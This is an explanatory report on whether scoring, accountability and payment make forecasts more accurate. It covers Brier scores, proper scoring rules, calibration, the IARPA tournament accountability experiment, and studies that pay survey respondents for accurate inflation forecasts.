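# Unscored and scored forecasts: does accountability make predictions more accurate?

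## What makes a forecast scored or unscored, and how is accuracy measured?

An *unscored forecast* is a prediction whose maker does not expect anyone to check it against the outcome by a stated rule, such as a columnist's warning of recession, a friend's hunch about the next election, or an executive's guess at the year when machines will match human abilities. A *scored forecast* answers a question whose resolution rule states beforehand what will count as yes and what as no. Someone records the forecast before the outcome is known and grades it afterward. Meteorologists have graded forecasts for more than a century, and large tournaments have done the same for politics and economics since 2011. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have studied whether the grading, or the money and reputation that often come with it, makes predictions more accurate.

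Suppose that in 2015 two people consider whether Bashar al-Assad will lose the presidency of Syria. One says over dinner that Assad can't last much longer. The other enters a forecasting tournament and puts the chance that Assad will be out by the end of 2016 at 40%. The tournament question and the 40% come from *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), which uses them to explain how tournaments work. Assad stayed in office until December 2024. The tournament forecast would be scored at the end of 2016. The dinner remark had no deadline, so its speaker could admit the mistake in 2017 or claim to have been right in 2024, and nobody could prove either reading wrong.

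The two forecasts differ in more than the deadline. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament as a level-playing-field competition. Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site, and its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives a fair idea of what entering a tournament involves. The question text sets the deadline, and credible media reports determine the outcome unless the text names another source. Forecasts stay on a permanent record, so a forecaster can revise a forecast but cannot delete it or withdraw from the question. Each forecast earns a score for every day it stands. Forecasters get feedback from their profile pages, which show their scores beside the crowd's, and leaderboards list scores by user name. Some tournaments also offer money. Other forecasters can read and challenge the reasoning, whereas the dinner guest's audience reacts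 immediately to how the remark sounds, well before the outcome in Syria is known.

Forecasters in the tournament must also give a number. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chances of success at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to Mellers and colleagues, Kennedy allegedly took the phrase to mean better odds than that. Vague wording also makes predictions hard to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could mean access for thousands of users or billions. Even a precise forecast is hard to grade if the forecaster gave no level of confidence.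 Someone whose predictions come true half the time is doing well if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly if they claimed 90%.

These features usually occur together, so comparing tournament forecasters with pundits is a poor test of any one of them. If the tournament forecasters are more accurate, the gap could come from the resolution rules, the scores, the prize money, the kind of person who enters tournaments, or the questions. The same problem applies to the best-known success, the Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Mellers and Tetlock. It won four yearly tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Mellers and colleagues credit finding talented forecasters, training them, putting them in teams, grouping the best into elite teams, and using better algorithms to combine the forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments*, also by the team,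 adds incentives for rigorous thinking. Every rival in those tournaments was scored too, so the victory is little evidence of what scoring contributed. Open Philanthropy makes the general point that a difference in accuracy does not reveal its cause without random assignment or an equivalent method.

Grading and named attribution sometimes occur separately. Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, published in 2005, graded the experts but promised them anonymity. Open Philanthropy's grant staff forecast under their own names, in view of their colleagues, but often on questions too loosely worded to grade. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that vary one feature and hold the others constant.

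### Five routes from scoring to accuracy

People who expect to be scored may work harder. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists time spent deliberating and frequency of updating among the key predictors of accuracy in the IARPA tournaments, and Mellers and colleagues call updating the strongest single behavioural predictor. That is suggestive, but the project scored all of these forecasters, so the finding doesn't show whether scoring made them more diligent.

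Reporting a forecast sincerely is different from thinking hard about it. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, from quality, the match between the forecast and what happened. A dinner guest who privately thinks Assad's fall is 60% likely but announces it as a certainty fails on consistency, even if Assad does fall. Scores and payments might close the gap between what forecasters believe and what they report by rewarding honesty. Economists have designed many payment schemes for this purpose, which Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) survey in *A penny for your thoughts*.

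Scoring also gives forecasters feedback. Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) tabulated 85 forecasts of rain made at the US Weather Bureau. When the stated chance was between 80% and 100%, rain fell only half the time. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the probability scale. A forecaster with no record could not do this, because the error shows up only when forecasts are tallied against outcomes.

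The remaining two routes do not require anyone to improve. First, a track record, meaning a forecaster's accumulated scores on resolved questions, lets an organiser pick out people who are already good. The Good Judgment Project did this each year with its top 2%, whom it called superforecasters. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions, whereas they should have slipped back towards the average if their scores had been luck. Second, when many forecasts are combined into one estimate, past scores can serve as weights, so that better forecasters count for more.

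Scoring can improve accuracy by changing what a person predicts, through effort, sincerity and feedback, or by changing which predictions people listen to, through selection and weighting. If most of the improvement comes from selection, an offhand remark from someone with an excellent track record deserves nearly as much trust as that person's tournament entries. If most of it comes from effort and sincerity, the same person's offhand remarks should be noticeably less accurate.

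### The Brier score and honest reporting

Brier's 1950 paper also supplied the measure that most of this literature uses. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a forecaster gave each possible answer and the outcome, which is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. A forecaster who says 70% on a yes-or-no question scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

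Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system" by saying something other than what they believe because it scores better. Many natural-looking rules do reward this. Suppose the score is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, with higher scores better. *Scores FAQ*, from Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses this rule as its example of what to avoid. The rule encourages everyone to exaggerate. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but saying 100% raises the expected score to 0.70.

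A *proper scoring rule* removes the temptation. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the one the forecaster actually believes, and as strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and a little algebra shows it. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster believes and *q* the probability the forecaster states. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is 2(1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* it does not, and the score is 2*q*². The expected score is therefore

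*p* × 2(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × 2*q*² = 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)².

The term 2*p*(1 − *p*) depends only on the forecaster's belief, *p*, so the stated forecast, *q*, doesn't affect it. The term 2(*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for misreporting that belief, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.42. Saying 90% for effect, a gap of 0.2, adds 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 and worsens the expected score to 0.50, the same as if the forecaster had claimed to know nothing and said 50%. Saying 100% worsens it to 0.60.

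Because the Brier score squares errors, it strongly discourages large exaggerations but gives forecasters little reason to be exact. A forecaster who believes 70% but says 75% raises their expected score by only 0.005, where lower scores are better. Any incentive to work harder comes from the other term in the expected score, which shrinks on average as the forecaster learns more. Suppose an evening's research would move the forecaster from 70% to either 90% or 50%, with equal chances. The expected score after the research is the average of 0.18 and 0.50, or 0.34, compared with 0.42 without it. Whether an improvement of 0.08 justifies the evening's work depends on how much the score matters to the forecaster.

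Other proper rules behave similarly. Metaculus uses one based on the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, with higher scores being better. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of +28 for forecasting 80% and +21 for forecasting 90%. This assumes that forecasters want the best expected score. Those who want to finish first, or to look good beside the others, may do better by other means. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which a forecaster uses puppet accounts to enter bad forecasts on purpose.

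### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can earn the same Brier score for different reasons, because the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

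Suppose that, out of 100 days, 40 look unsettled and 60 look fair. Rain falls on 24 of the unsettled days and 6 of the fair ones, for a total of 30 rainy days. Three forecasters forecast these days as follows.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain on 40 unsettled days | Chance of rain on 60 fair days | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 30% | 0.42 |
| Ben | 60% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Carla | 90% | 10% | 0.37 |

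Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts distinguish the two kinds of day, which improves his score by 0.12. Carla distinguishes them as well as Ben does, but it rains after only 60% of her 90% forecasts, and this overconfidence worsens her score by 0.07. Carla could fix this by checking her record and saying 60% instead of 90% in future. Anna's problem is harder to fix because she would have to learn enough about the weather to tell the two kinds of day apart.

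Forecasters can easily be well calibrated if they make uninformative predictions. Open Philanthropy gives the extreme example of predicting with 50% confidence that a fair coin will land heads. Brier scores can also mislead when compared across topics, because some things are easier to predict than others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that competing forecasters' scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A weather forecaster with a better Brier score than a political analyst may just be predicting easier things. The same problem affects comparisons of scored and unscored forecasts, since people who make predictions in conversation rarely pick the questions that a tournament would.

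Many studies count only the probability of "yes", so a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, half the figure above. This version runs from 0 to 1, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy used it to grade 743 of its staff's predictions and reported a score of .217 against .250 for chance, or 0.434 against 0.50 on the 0 to 2 scale (converted). It attributed the modest advantage mostly to good calibration. The two versions are easy to confuse. Mellers and colleagues, for example, write out the full sums for the Assad question but print 0.16 and 0.36 as the answers, when the sums come to 0.32 and 0.72. From here on, this report gives Brier scores on the 0 to 2 scale and uses "converted" to mark figures doubled from the shorter one.

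### How much one outcome can show

Assad's survival to the end of 2016 did not prove the 40% forecast wrong, because a 40% forecast allows for both outcomes. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be proved wrong by a single event. One outcome still gives some evidence about which forecaster is more accurate. If one forecaster said 90% and another said 60%, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of only 1.5 if the event happens, and towards the second by a factor of 4 if it doesn't.

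Strong evidence of a forecaster's accuracy takes a long time to accumulate. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) show in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that if ten independent events each have a forecast of 70%, the expected success rate has a standard error of 0.14, so anything from five to nine successes is compatible with perfect calibration. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculate in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that a forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% probability of building a better record than someone tossing a coin. Telling a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 89% accuracy from a rival with 85% would take 2,588 years. These figures rest on assumptions chosen to favour the forecaster.

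Tournaments get around the difficulty by asking hundreds of questions. This works only to the extent that the questions are independent of one another. A presidential election produces about fifty state results, but a polling error in one state tends to appear in others too. By Grimmer and colleagues' formula, if a forecaster's errors had a correlation of 0.5 between states, fifty state results from one election would measure the forecaster's accuracy about as precisely as two independent results.

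## Does holding forecasters accountable make them more accurate?

Psychologists studied accountability for decades before the big forecasting tournaments, mostly with laboratory tasks whose answers the researchers already knew. *Accountability* means expecting to have to answer to someone for a judgement. Under *outcome accountability* people answer for whether they were right, and under *process accountability* they answer for how they reasoned. A weather forecaster has outcome accountability if the manager looks only at Brier scores, and process accountability if the manager looks only at the reasoning behind the forecasts.

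Scoring a forecast creates outcome accountability if the forecaster expects someone to look at the score. The dinner guest who predicted Assad's fall had almost no outcome accountability, but someone at the table might have asked for reasons, so even a casual forecast can carry a little process accountability.

### What laboratory experiments found

Philip Tetlock ran many of the early experiments on accountability. Tetlock and Kim (1987) asked people to predict how others had answered a personality test. Participants who expected to explain their reasoning had more realistic confidence in their predictions than those who did not.

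The benefit depends on whether people know their audience's views. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's 2021 doctoral thesis on accountability, describes how Tetlock asked people to take positions on controversial social issues and told them they would have to justify themselves. When they knew what their audience thought, their answers drifted towards its views. When they didn't know, they thought about the issue in a more complex way, since they had to prepare for objections from any side.

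The timing of accountability also matters. People tend to give too much weight to the evidence they see first. In another of Tetlock's experiments, expecting to have to justify a judgement reduced this tendency, but only among people who knew about the requirement before they saw the evidence. People who learn that they must justify a judgement only after committing to it tend to look for ways to defend it. Some experiments also found that they persist with a failing plan, but Sluga notes that a later attempt to replicate this effect failed.

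In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) asked when accountability reduces biases, when it does nothing and when it makes them worse. Tetlock later told the journalist Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The forms that work are hard to set up, because people must expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

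Television pundits meet few of these conditions, because they usually know what their audience wants to hear and have old predictions to defend. Tournament forecasters come closer. The organisers grade their forecasts against events, so guessing at someone's opinion doesn't help, and forecasters can revise a forecast at any time.

Professionals respond to their audiences as students do. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. But in *Accountability and the quality of regulatory judgment processes*, accountability helped professional regulators recall information more accurately and avoid giving undue weight to the latest evidence.

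But better recall and more careful thought don't necessarily make predictions more accurate. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions and found that accountability improved their confidence judgements in some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. A 2017 experiment, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no benefit either. Having to justify a prediction may mainly reduce overconfidence, which would have helped Carla with her rain forecasts but not Anna.

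Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants to judge other people's attitudes, and compared holding them accountable for how they made their judgements (process accountability) with holding them accountable for the results (outcome accountability). Process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities, while outcome accountability made the judgements noisier and less accurate. They argued that demanding good results gives people a reason to try harder but no guidance on how, and compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

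Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, found a similar pattern across the experimental literature. Process accountability generally made people more attentive and more thorough in their search for information. Psychologists suspected that outcome accountability stressed people so much that their thinking became rigid, whereas people who answer for their methods feel safe as long as the methods are defensible. Among the exceptions, De Langhe and colleagues (2011) found that outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that require people to take in a pattern of cues at once.

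If these results carried over to real forecasting, tournaments would be badly designed. They hold people responsible for outcomes, and usually for nothing else.

### A ten-month experiment

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, tested this in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), using the fourth year of the IARPA tournament (August 2014 to June 2015). The tournament had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. As on Good Judgment Open, forecasters could update their probabilities until a question resolved, and the researchers averaged their daily Brier scores.

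The researchers recruited 1,850 participants for the main experiment through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Of these, 94% had completed four years of higher education and 39% had forecast in the previous year's tournament, so they were not a typical sample of the public. They took a 90-minute online course that taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened in the past. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three forms of accountability. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

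Forecasters in the outcome group were told that only accuracy counted, however they achieved it. Whenever a question resolved, they received their Brier scores, their average and their rank.

The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as making more forecasts per question and including more links in written explanations. The other half came from ratings by forecasters outside the experiment, who judged how useful those explanations were and how well they applied the course. Members of the process group learned how each question turned out, but did not get a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended.

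The *hybrid* group was accountable for both, with accuracy and process counting equally.

Chang and colleagues also wanted a group with no accountability, so they had its members answer the same questions on a separate platform without training or feedback. The table shows how accurate each group's average forecast was.

| Group | Part of the study | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | Main experiment | 0.277 |
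| Outcome accountability, no training | Main experiment | 0.269 |
| Hybrid accountability | Main experiment | 0.297 |
| Process accountability | Main experiment | 0.330 |
| Outcome accountability | Control comparison | 0.282 |
| No accountability | Control comparison | 0.411 |

The largest gap, between 0.411 and 0.282, is big. If every question had two possible answers and a group did equally well on all of them, a score of 0.411 would mean giving the correct answer a 55% probability, and 0.282 would mean giving it 62%. The unaccountable forecasters did only modestly better than they would have by always answering 50%.

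Chang and colleagues express the gap as a Cohen's *d* of 0.49, or about half a standard deviation. That standard deviation measures how much scores varied between the 135 questions in the analysis, not between people, so the figure doesn't show how often an accountable forecaster would beat an unaccountable one.

### How far to trust the no-accountability comparison

Chang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of this comparison. In their methods, they write that they recruited people for the separate platform through media coverage of earlier tournaments and randomly assigned them to either outcome accountability, with about 15 minutes of training, or no accountability. In their results, they write that the groups were not well matched and that they did not randomly assign people to the control condition.

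The account in the methods section is probably the right one for the published scores, because the study reports two outcome groups with different averages and standard deviations, and describes the 0.49 gap as coming from the experiment on the separate platform. If so, the remark about non-random assignment would mean that the researchers didn't randomise people between the main experiment and the separate platform.

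If so, the result is stronger than the paper suggests. Both groups in the comparison used the same platform and were recruited the same way, so neither the platform nor the recruitment can explain the gap. The outcome group on the separate platform also scored 0.282, almost the same as the 0.277 in the main experiment, even though the separate platform had fewer entry requirements, so platform and recruitment made little difference among people who received scores.

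If the account in the results is right, much of the gap could come from who was in each group. Enthusiasts who had to complete psychological and political knowledge tests before starting would probably be more accurate than people who signed up after reading an article, whether or not they were scored.

Knowing how many people were in the no-accountability group and how often they updated their forecasts would also help settle the matter, but neither the study nor its *Appendix* gives these figures. The 1,850 participants are all in the three accountable groups of the main experiment.

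Averaging cancels out individual errors, so a large group beats a small one of equal skill, but this advantage shrinks quickly as groups grow. If individual forecasts scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and the errors are independent, averaging *n* forecasts leaves random error that adds 2 × 0.25² / *n* to the Brier score. That is 0.0125 for ten people and about 0.001 for a hundred. Group size alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.129, because the no-accountability group would need to have had about one forecaster per question.

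Accountability may improve scores by prompting people to update their forecasts. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who says 30% on the first day and never updates scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 every day. Another who also starts at 30% but lowers the forecast to 5% halfway through scores 0.18 for the first half and 0.005 for the second, which averages to about 0.09. Both were equally accurate on day one, and the second has about half the average error only because they updated.

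People who never see a score have less reason to come back. If that explains the gap, accountability improved accuracy by keeping people involved for ten months, not by making them think better when they first considered a question. The distinction matters for casual predictions, which people usually make once. Comparing the two groups' first forecasts would help show how much worse a casual prediction is for being unscored, but Chang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

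### Training and feedback

The accountable forecasters on the separate platform had some training, unlike the unaccountable ones. Chang and colleagues reply that training made no difference. In the main experiment, outcome-accountable forecasters scored 0.277 with training and 0.269 without it, a difference well within chance.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because both of those groups were getting scores. A forecaster who sees a bad Brier score after every overconfident prediction may learn from the scores what the course would have taught. Training could still matter a good deal to people who get no scores, who are the people in question. The null result is also a little odd, because the same research team had found in earlier years that its training made forecasters more accurate. Chang and colleagues rely on that finding to defend the guidelines they gave to the process group.

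The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of expecting to be judged from the effect of feedback. The outcome group expected to answer for its accuracy and saw its scores and rank, while the no-accountability group had none of these, so any of them could have produced the gap. Researchers could separate the two effects better by telling one group that it will receive scores but withholding them until the end, so that its members feel accountable but can't learn from their mistakes.

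The process group's feedback was fairly close to this, since the group didn't receive full Brier scores until the season ended. It scored 0.330, between the unaccountable forecasters and the outcome group. But its members were also pursuing a different goal, so their score doesn't show the effect of feedback alone.

The unaccountable forecasters were also quite different from pundits. They had volunteered for a tournament, the questions had fixed deadlines, and they had to state probabilities. Many probably assumed that somebody would check their answers. The experiment therefore tests the effect of showing people their scores and holding them to account when they already follow most of the other practices of scored forecasting. The gap in accuracy between a tournament forecaster and a columnist who never states a probability could well be larger.

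The comparison is decent evidence that outcome accountability makes a crowd's forecasts more accurate, but poor evidence of how much accountability affects any one person's judgement.

### Accountability for results against accountability for reasoning

The three-way comparison in the main experiment is more reliable, because the researchers clearly assigned people at random and the groups were similar in age, education and nationality. The outcome group beat the process group by 0.053 (*d* = 0.23), and the hybrid group also beat the process group (*d* = 0.15).

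These figures again describe the average forecast of each group, and the differences between individuals in different groups were smaller. In the *Appendix*, which rescales scores for question difficulty, process-accountable forecasters were about a tenth of a standard deviation less accurate than outcome-accountable ones. Type of accountability, team membership and use of the training concepts together explained only 5% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

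Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. The hybrid group was about as accurate as the outcome group throughout. When forecasts were averaged, the outcome group's lead over the process group also grew within each question as the deadline approached.

Forecasters who reported using more of the training concepts were more accurate, and the *Appendix* shows that this was equally true under all three forms of accountability. Useless concepts therefore don't explain why the process group was the least accurate of the three, despite having the strongest incentive to apply them. Chang and colleagues had predicted something like this. They expected people who answer for following good practice to stick to it even when events call for something else, and people who answer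 for results to experiment until they found what worked.

This version of process accountability may not have been the best possible one. Members of the process group knew in general terms how the researchers calculated their scores, but not which behaviours counted. For the first three months they received examples of good explanations instead of ratings of their own. The outcome group got a clear number whenever a question resolved, about three times a month. Some of its advantage may have come from this better feedback, which would not support a general claim about accountability for results versus reasoning. Chang and colleagues accept that a critic could always call their process condition unfairly weak.

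The sample feedback letter in the *Appendix* has a flaw in the other direction. It is addressed to process-accountable forecasters, but it first tells them that they "will be judged on the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)" and only then explains how the researchers will evaluate their process. If the researchers sent it in that form, some of the process group may have thought that accuracy counted, which would have hidden part of the difference between the two groups.

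Process accountability did make people better at explaining their forecasts. Outside forecasters who read an explanation from the process group changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of the changes were improvements, regardless of which group wrote the explanation. So the process group's explanations helped readers more, even though its own forecasts were worse.

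Readers rated the process group's explanations higher largely because they were longer and used more of the training concepts. Once the researchers accounted for these differences, the group's advantage disappeared. More accurate forecasters tended to write more useful explanations, but the correlation was only 0.27. A persuasive argument is some evidence of a good forecaster, but much weaker evidence than a track record.

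### Why a laboratory and a tournament can disagree

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that outcome accountability made people less accurate, while Chang and colleagues found that it made people more accurate than process accountability did. Both findings can be right because the participants were in very different situations.

Most laboratory experiments last a single session. People who are accountable for results but never find out how they are doing feel the pressure without being able to learn from feedback. Forecasters in the tournament had ten months and up to 137 questions to learn from. The tournament results fit this explanation, since the outcome group had no clear individual advantage on the early questions but gained one later. If the tournament had ended after a few weeks, its results might have looked much more like those from the laboratory.

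The tasks also rewarded different approaches. In the laboratory, experimenters know the right answers and can often say in advance which method will find them. Participants can then usually do no better than follow that method carefully. Patil and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) in which people who were accountable for accuracy were less likely to use a rule the experimenters had given them, and looked for something better. Doing so hurts accuracy when the rule is the best available, but it can help in geopolitics, where nobody has such a rule.

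Process accountability took different forms in the two settings. In most laboratory studies, participants know they will have to explain themselves but not what their evaluators regard as good reasoning, so the safest response is to think hard and consider every side. Chang and colleagues gave their forecasters a list of recommended practices, as an employer might, and people can follow a list without much thought. Patil and colleagues had warned that process accountability could work worse in organisations than in laboratories for this reason.

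They also suspected that experimenters had treated the two groups differently. Process-accountable participants usually expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests that somebody values their opinion. Outcome-accountable participants often got no conversation, only a bonus for good results. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability in the laboratory may have come from being taken seriously. This is a conjecture, and the experiments that Patil and colleagues reviewed were not designed to test it.

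On this account, outcome accountability needs time and frequent feedback to work. Chang and colleagues think their results are most relevant to questions with moderate uncertainty, such as forecasts 12 to 24 months ahead, and they leave open whether the benefits would survive with fewer chances to learn. Someone who makes one prediction about the next twenty years and expects to answer for it at the end is also under outcome accountability. But for nearly all of that time, like Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's participants, they are expected to be right and get no feedback on how to do it.

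## Does paying for accuracy improve predictions?

Paying for accuracy is another way to hold forecasters accountable. An *accuracy incentive* is a payment that depends on how close a forecast comes to the outcome, unlike a flat fee. The difference matters to economists because central banks rely on surveys of the public's price expectations, and most of these surveys pay people the same amount however carefully they answer.

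Payment, like scoring, may make people try harder and answer more sincerely. But a payment rule can also make answers worse by confusing people or tempting them to play it safe. Comparing paid with unpaid answers shows only the net result, so separating these effects requires other evidence, such as how long people spent and which answers changed.

Many of the experiments don't test forecasts, because researchers like questions they can mark immediately. They often ask instead about present facts, such as average earnings, or about odds they have just told the participants. People can look up average earnings but not next year's inflation rate.

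### Paying the public to forecast inflation

Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) tested accuracy incentives on a real forecast in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*. In September 2024 they recruited 1,000 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them what inflation would be over the next twelve months. They based the wording on a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that tracks the public's expectations.

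Participants on a flat fee received $2 for finishing the short survey and another $4 a year later. Others received $2 and, a year later, a bonus that depended on their accuracy. A perfect forecast earned $10, and each percentage point of error halved the bonus, so an error of one point left $5, two points $2.50 and five points about 31 cents. The researchers used past errors in the New York Fed's survey to set the amounts so that everyone could expect to earn about the same. They assigned people at random, and for this question half had a chance of a bonus.

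| | No bonus on this forecast | Bonus for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 | 500 |
| Average forecast | 6.13% | 2.73% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 23.78 | 16.98 |
| Forecasts rounded to a whole number | 91.4% | 77.2% |

Drobot and colleagues wrote before anyone knew the outcome, so they compared these averages with the 2.11% that professional forecasters expected. The price index that determined the bonuses ended up rising 2.8% in the year to September 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, September 2025* (2025). The average forecast was off by less than 0.1 percentage points among people who could earn a bonus, and by 3.3 percentage points among the rest.

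The near-perfect average was partly luck. With 500 people and such scattered answers, it could easily have landed between about 1.2% and 4.2%. The same calculation for people without a bonus gives a range of about 4.0% to 8.2%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain their error.

The average forecast can also be accurate when individual forecasts are very inaccurate. The root mean square error of individual forecasts (the square root of the average squared error) was about 24 percentage points without a bonus and 17 with one. That is a reduction of nearly a third, but a person whose inflation forecast is wrong by 17 points still knows very little about inflation. The professionals' forecasts had a standard deviation of only 0.29 points.

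Nearly all of the error in individual forecasts came from their scatter. The group not paid for accuracy tended to guess too high, which produced the gap between the averages, but this accounts for only about 2% of that group's mean squared error. Paying for accuracy helped mainly by reducing extreme forecasts. Drobot and colleagues estimate that people on the flat fee were 222% more likely to give an extreme forecast than people whose forecast was certain to count towards a bonus. The bonus also affected less extreme forecasts, since the two groups still differed after the researchers replaced the highest and lowest quarter of forecasts with less extreme values.

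Their paper also reports that payment closed a well-known gap between men's and women's forecasts. Women's forecasts were 7.0 points higher than men's among people on the flat fee, and 2.8 points higher among people certain to be paid for accuracy on this question. Both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be chance.

### More thought, or a quick search?

People with a bonus at stake seem to have tried harder. On average, the flat-fee group spent about nine and a half minutes on the survey, and the two groups with a bonus on the first forecast spent one to two minutes longer. They were also less likely to round their answers to a whole number.

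Drobot and colleagues got a better clue by also asking about inflation over the past twelve months, a question on which nobody could earn a bonus. People who could earn a bonus for their forecast were still closer to the truth, by roughly 9 to 11 points. A bonus for predicting next year's prices would not make a sincere but badly informed person know more about last year's, so the likelier explanation is that some people on the flat fee barely read the questions.

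People offered an accuracy bonus might also have looked up the answer. In a follow-up survey of 514 people, 8% of those without a bonus said they had consulted a source, compared with 15% of those with one. But for an extra 7% of people to lower the group's average by 3.4 points, they would have had to lower their own forecasts by almost 50 points on average. Some people may not have admitted to searching, but even if the true difference was three times as large, the extra searchers would have had to lower their forecasts by an average of 16 points.

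Looking up answers can matter much more when the questions are factual. In *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019) asked 3,696 people in Germany about average earnings and public spending per school pupil. They offered a random subset about a third of a euro extra for a "roughly correct" answer, meaning one within a range that would have included half of the previous year's answers.

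The offer of payment made people take longer over both questions. It also made their guesses about spending per pupil more accurate. Spending was €7,400 a year, but without the offer, a tenth of people guessed less than €50 and another tenth guessed more than €15,000. The offer did not improve guesses about earnings, even though most people underestimated earnings too.

Grewenig and colleagues suspected that payment improved guesses about spending but not earnings because the spending figures were easier to find. The German statistical office regularly publishes spending per pupil, but the researchers had calculated the earnings figures themselves. Payment also led more people to give exactly the spending figures that appeared at the top of online search results. In a new sample of more than 4,000 people, the researchers offered no money for accuracy but encouraged some people to use a search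 engine. This improved the spending guesses about as much as payment had. Telling people instead that a correct answer was important to the researchers had no effect.

Grewenig and colleagues see this as a reason for caution about accuracy incentives, because they wanted to know what people already believed. A forecasting organiser would take the opposite view. Finding the latest official figures is a good start to a forecast, and if a small bonus prompts someone to do it, the improvement is legitimate. But the earnings question shows that extra time doesn't help much if people have no relevant knowledge and can't find the answer.

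### Forecasts that payment did not change

Drobot and colleagues discuss two earlier studies of economic expectations that had different results. Roth and Wohlfart (2020) found that payment appeared to make no difference to beliefs about recessions. Andre and colleagues (2022) found no overall difference when they analysed unemployment and inflation together.

The second result is less of a contradiction than it seems. According to Drobot and colleagues, payment in that study did bring people's inflation forecasts closer to those of experts, and people spent more time on them. Payment didn't change their unemployment forecasts, and combining the two hid the effect on inflation forecasts. The study also paid people for matching the average expert forecast rather than the eventual outcome, which is harder to find out.

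Payment may affect inflation forecasts more because the usual question allows any answer. Someone who isn't concentrating can type 40%, whereas a set of plausible ranges would steer them towards a sensible answer. Drobot and colleagues later asked their participants to spread probabilities over ten ranges of inflation, and the forecasts were less scattered than the single numbers they had typed in earlier. By then the participants had also seen the Federal Reserve's forecasts, which might explain the difference, but earlier research found the same pattern in the New York Fed's survey. Better question design might achieve some of the same improvement as a bonus, at no cost.

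Professional forecasters may not need payment either. Drobot and colleagues report that Keane and Runkle (1990) found a lack of payment did not affect professionals' forecasts. Professionals usually have a reputation to protect, so they have a reason to be accurate even when they aren't paid for it.

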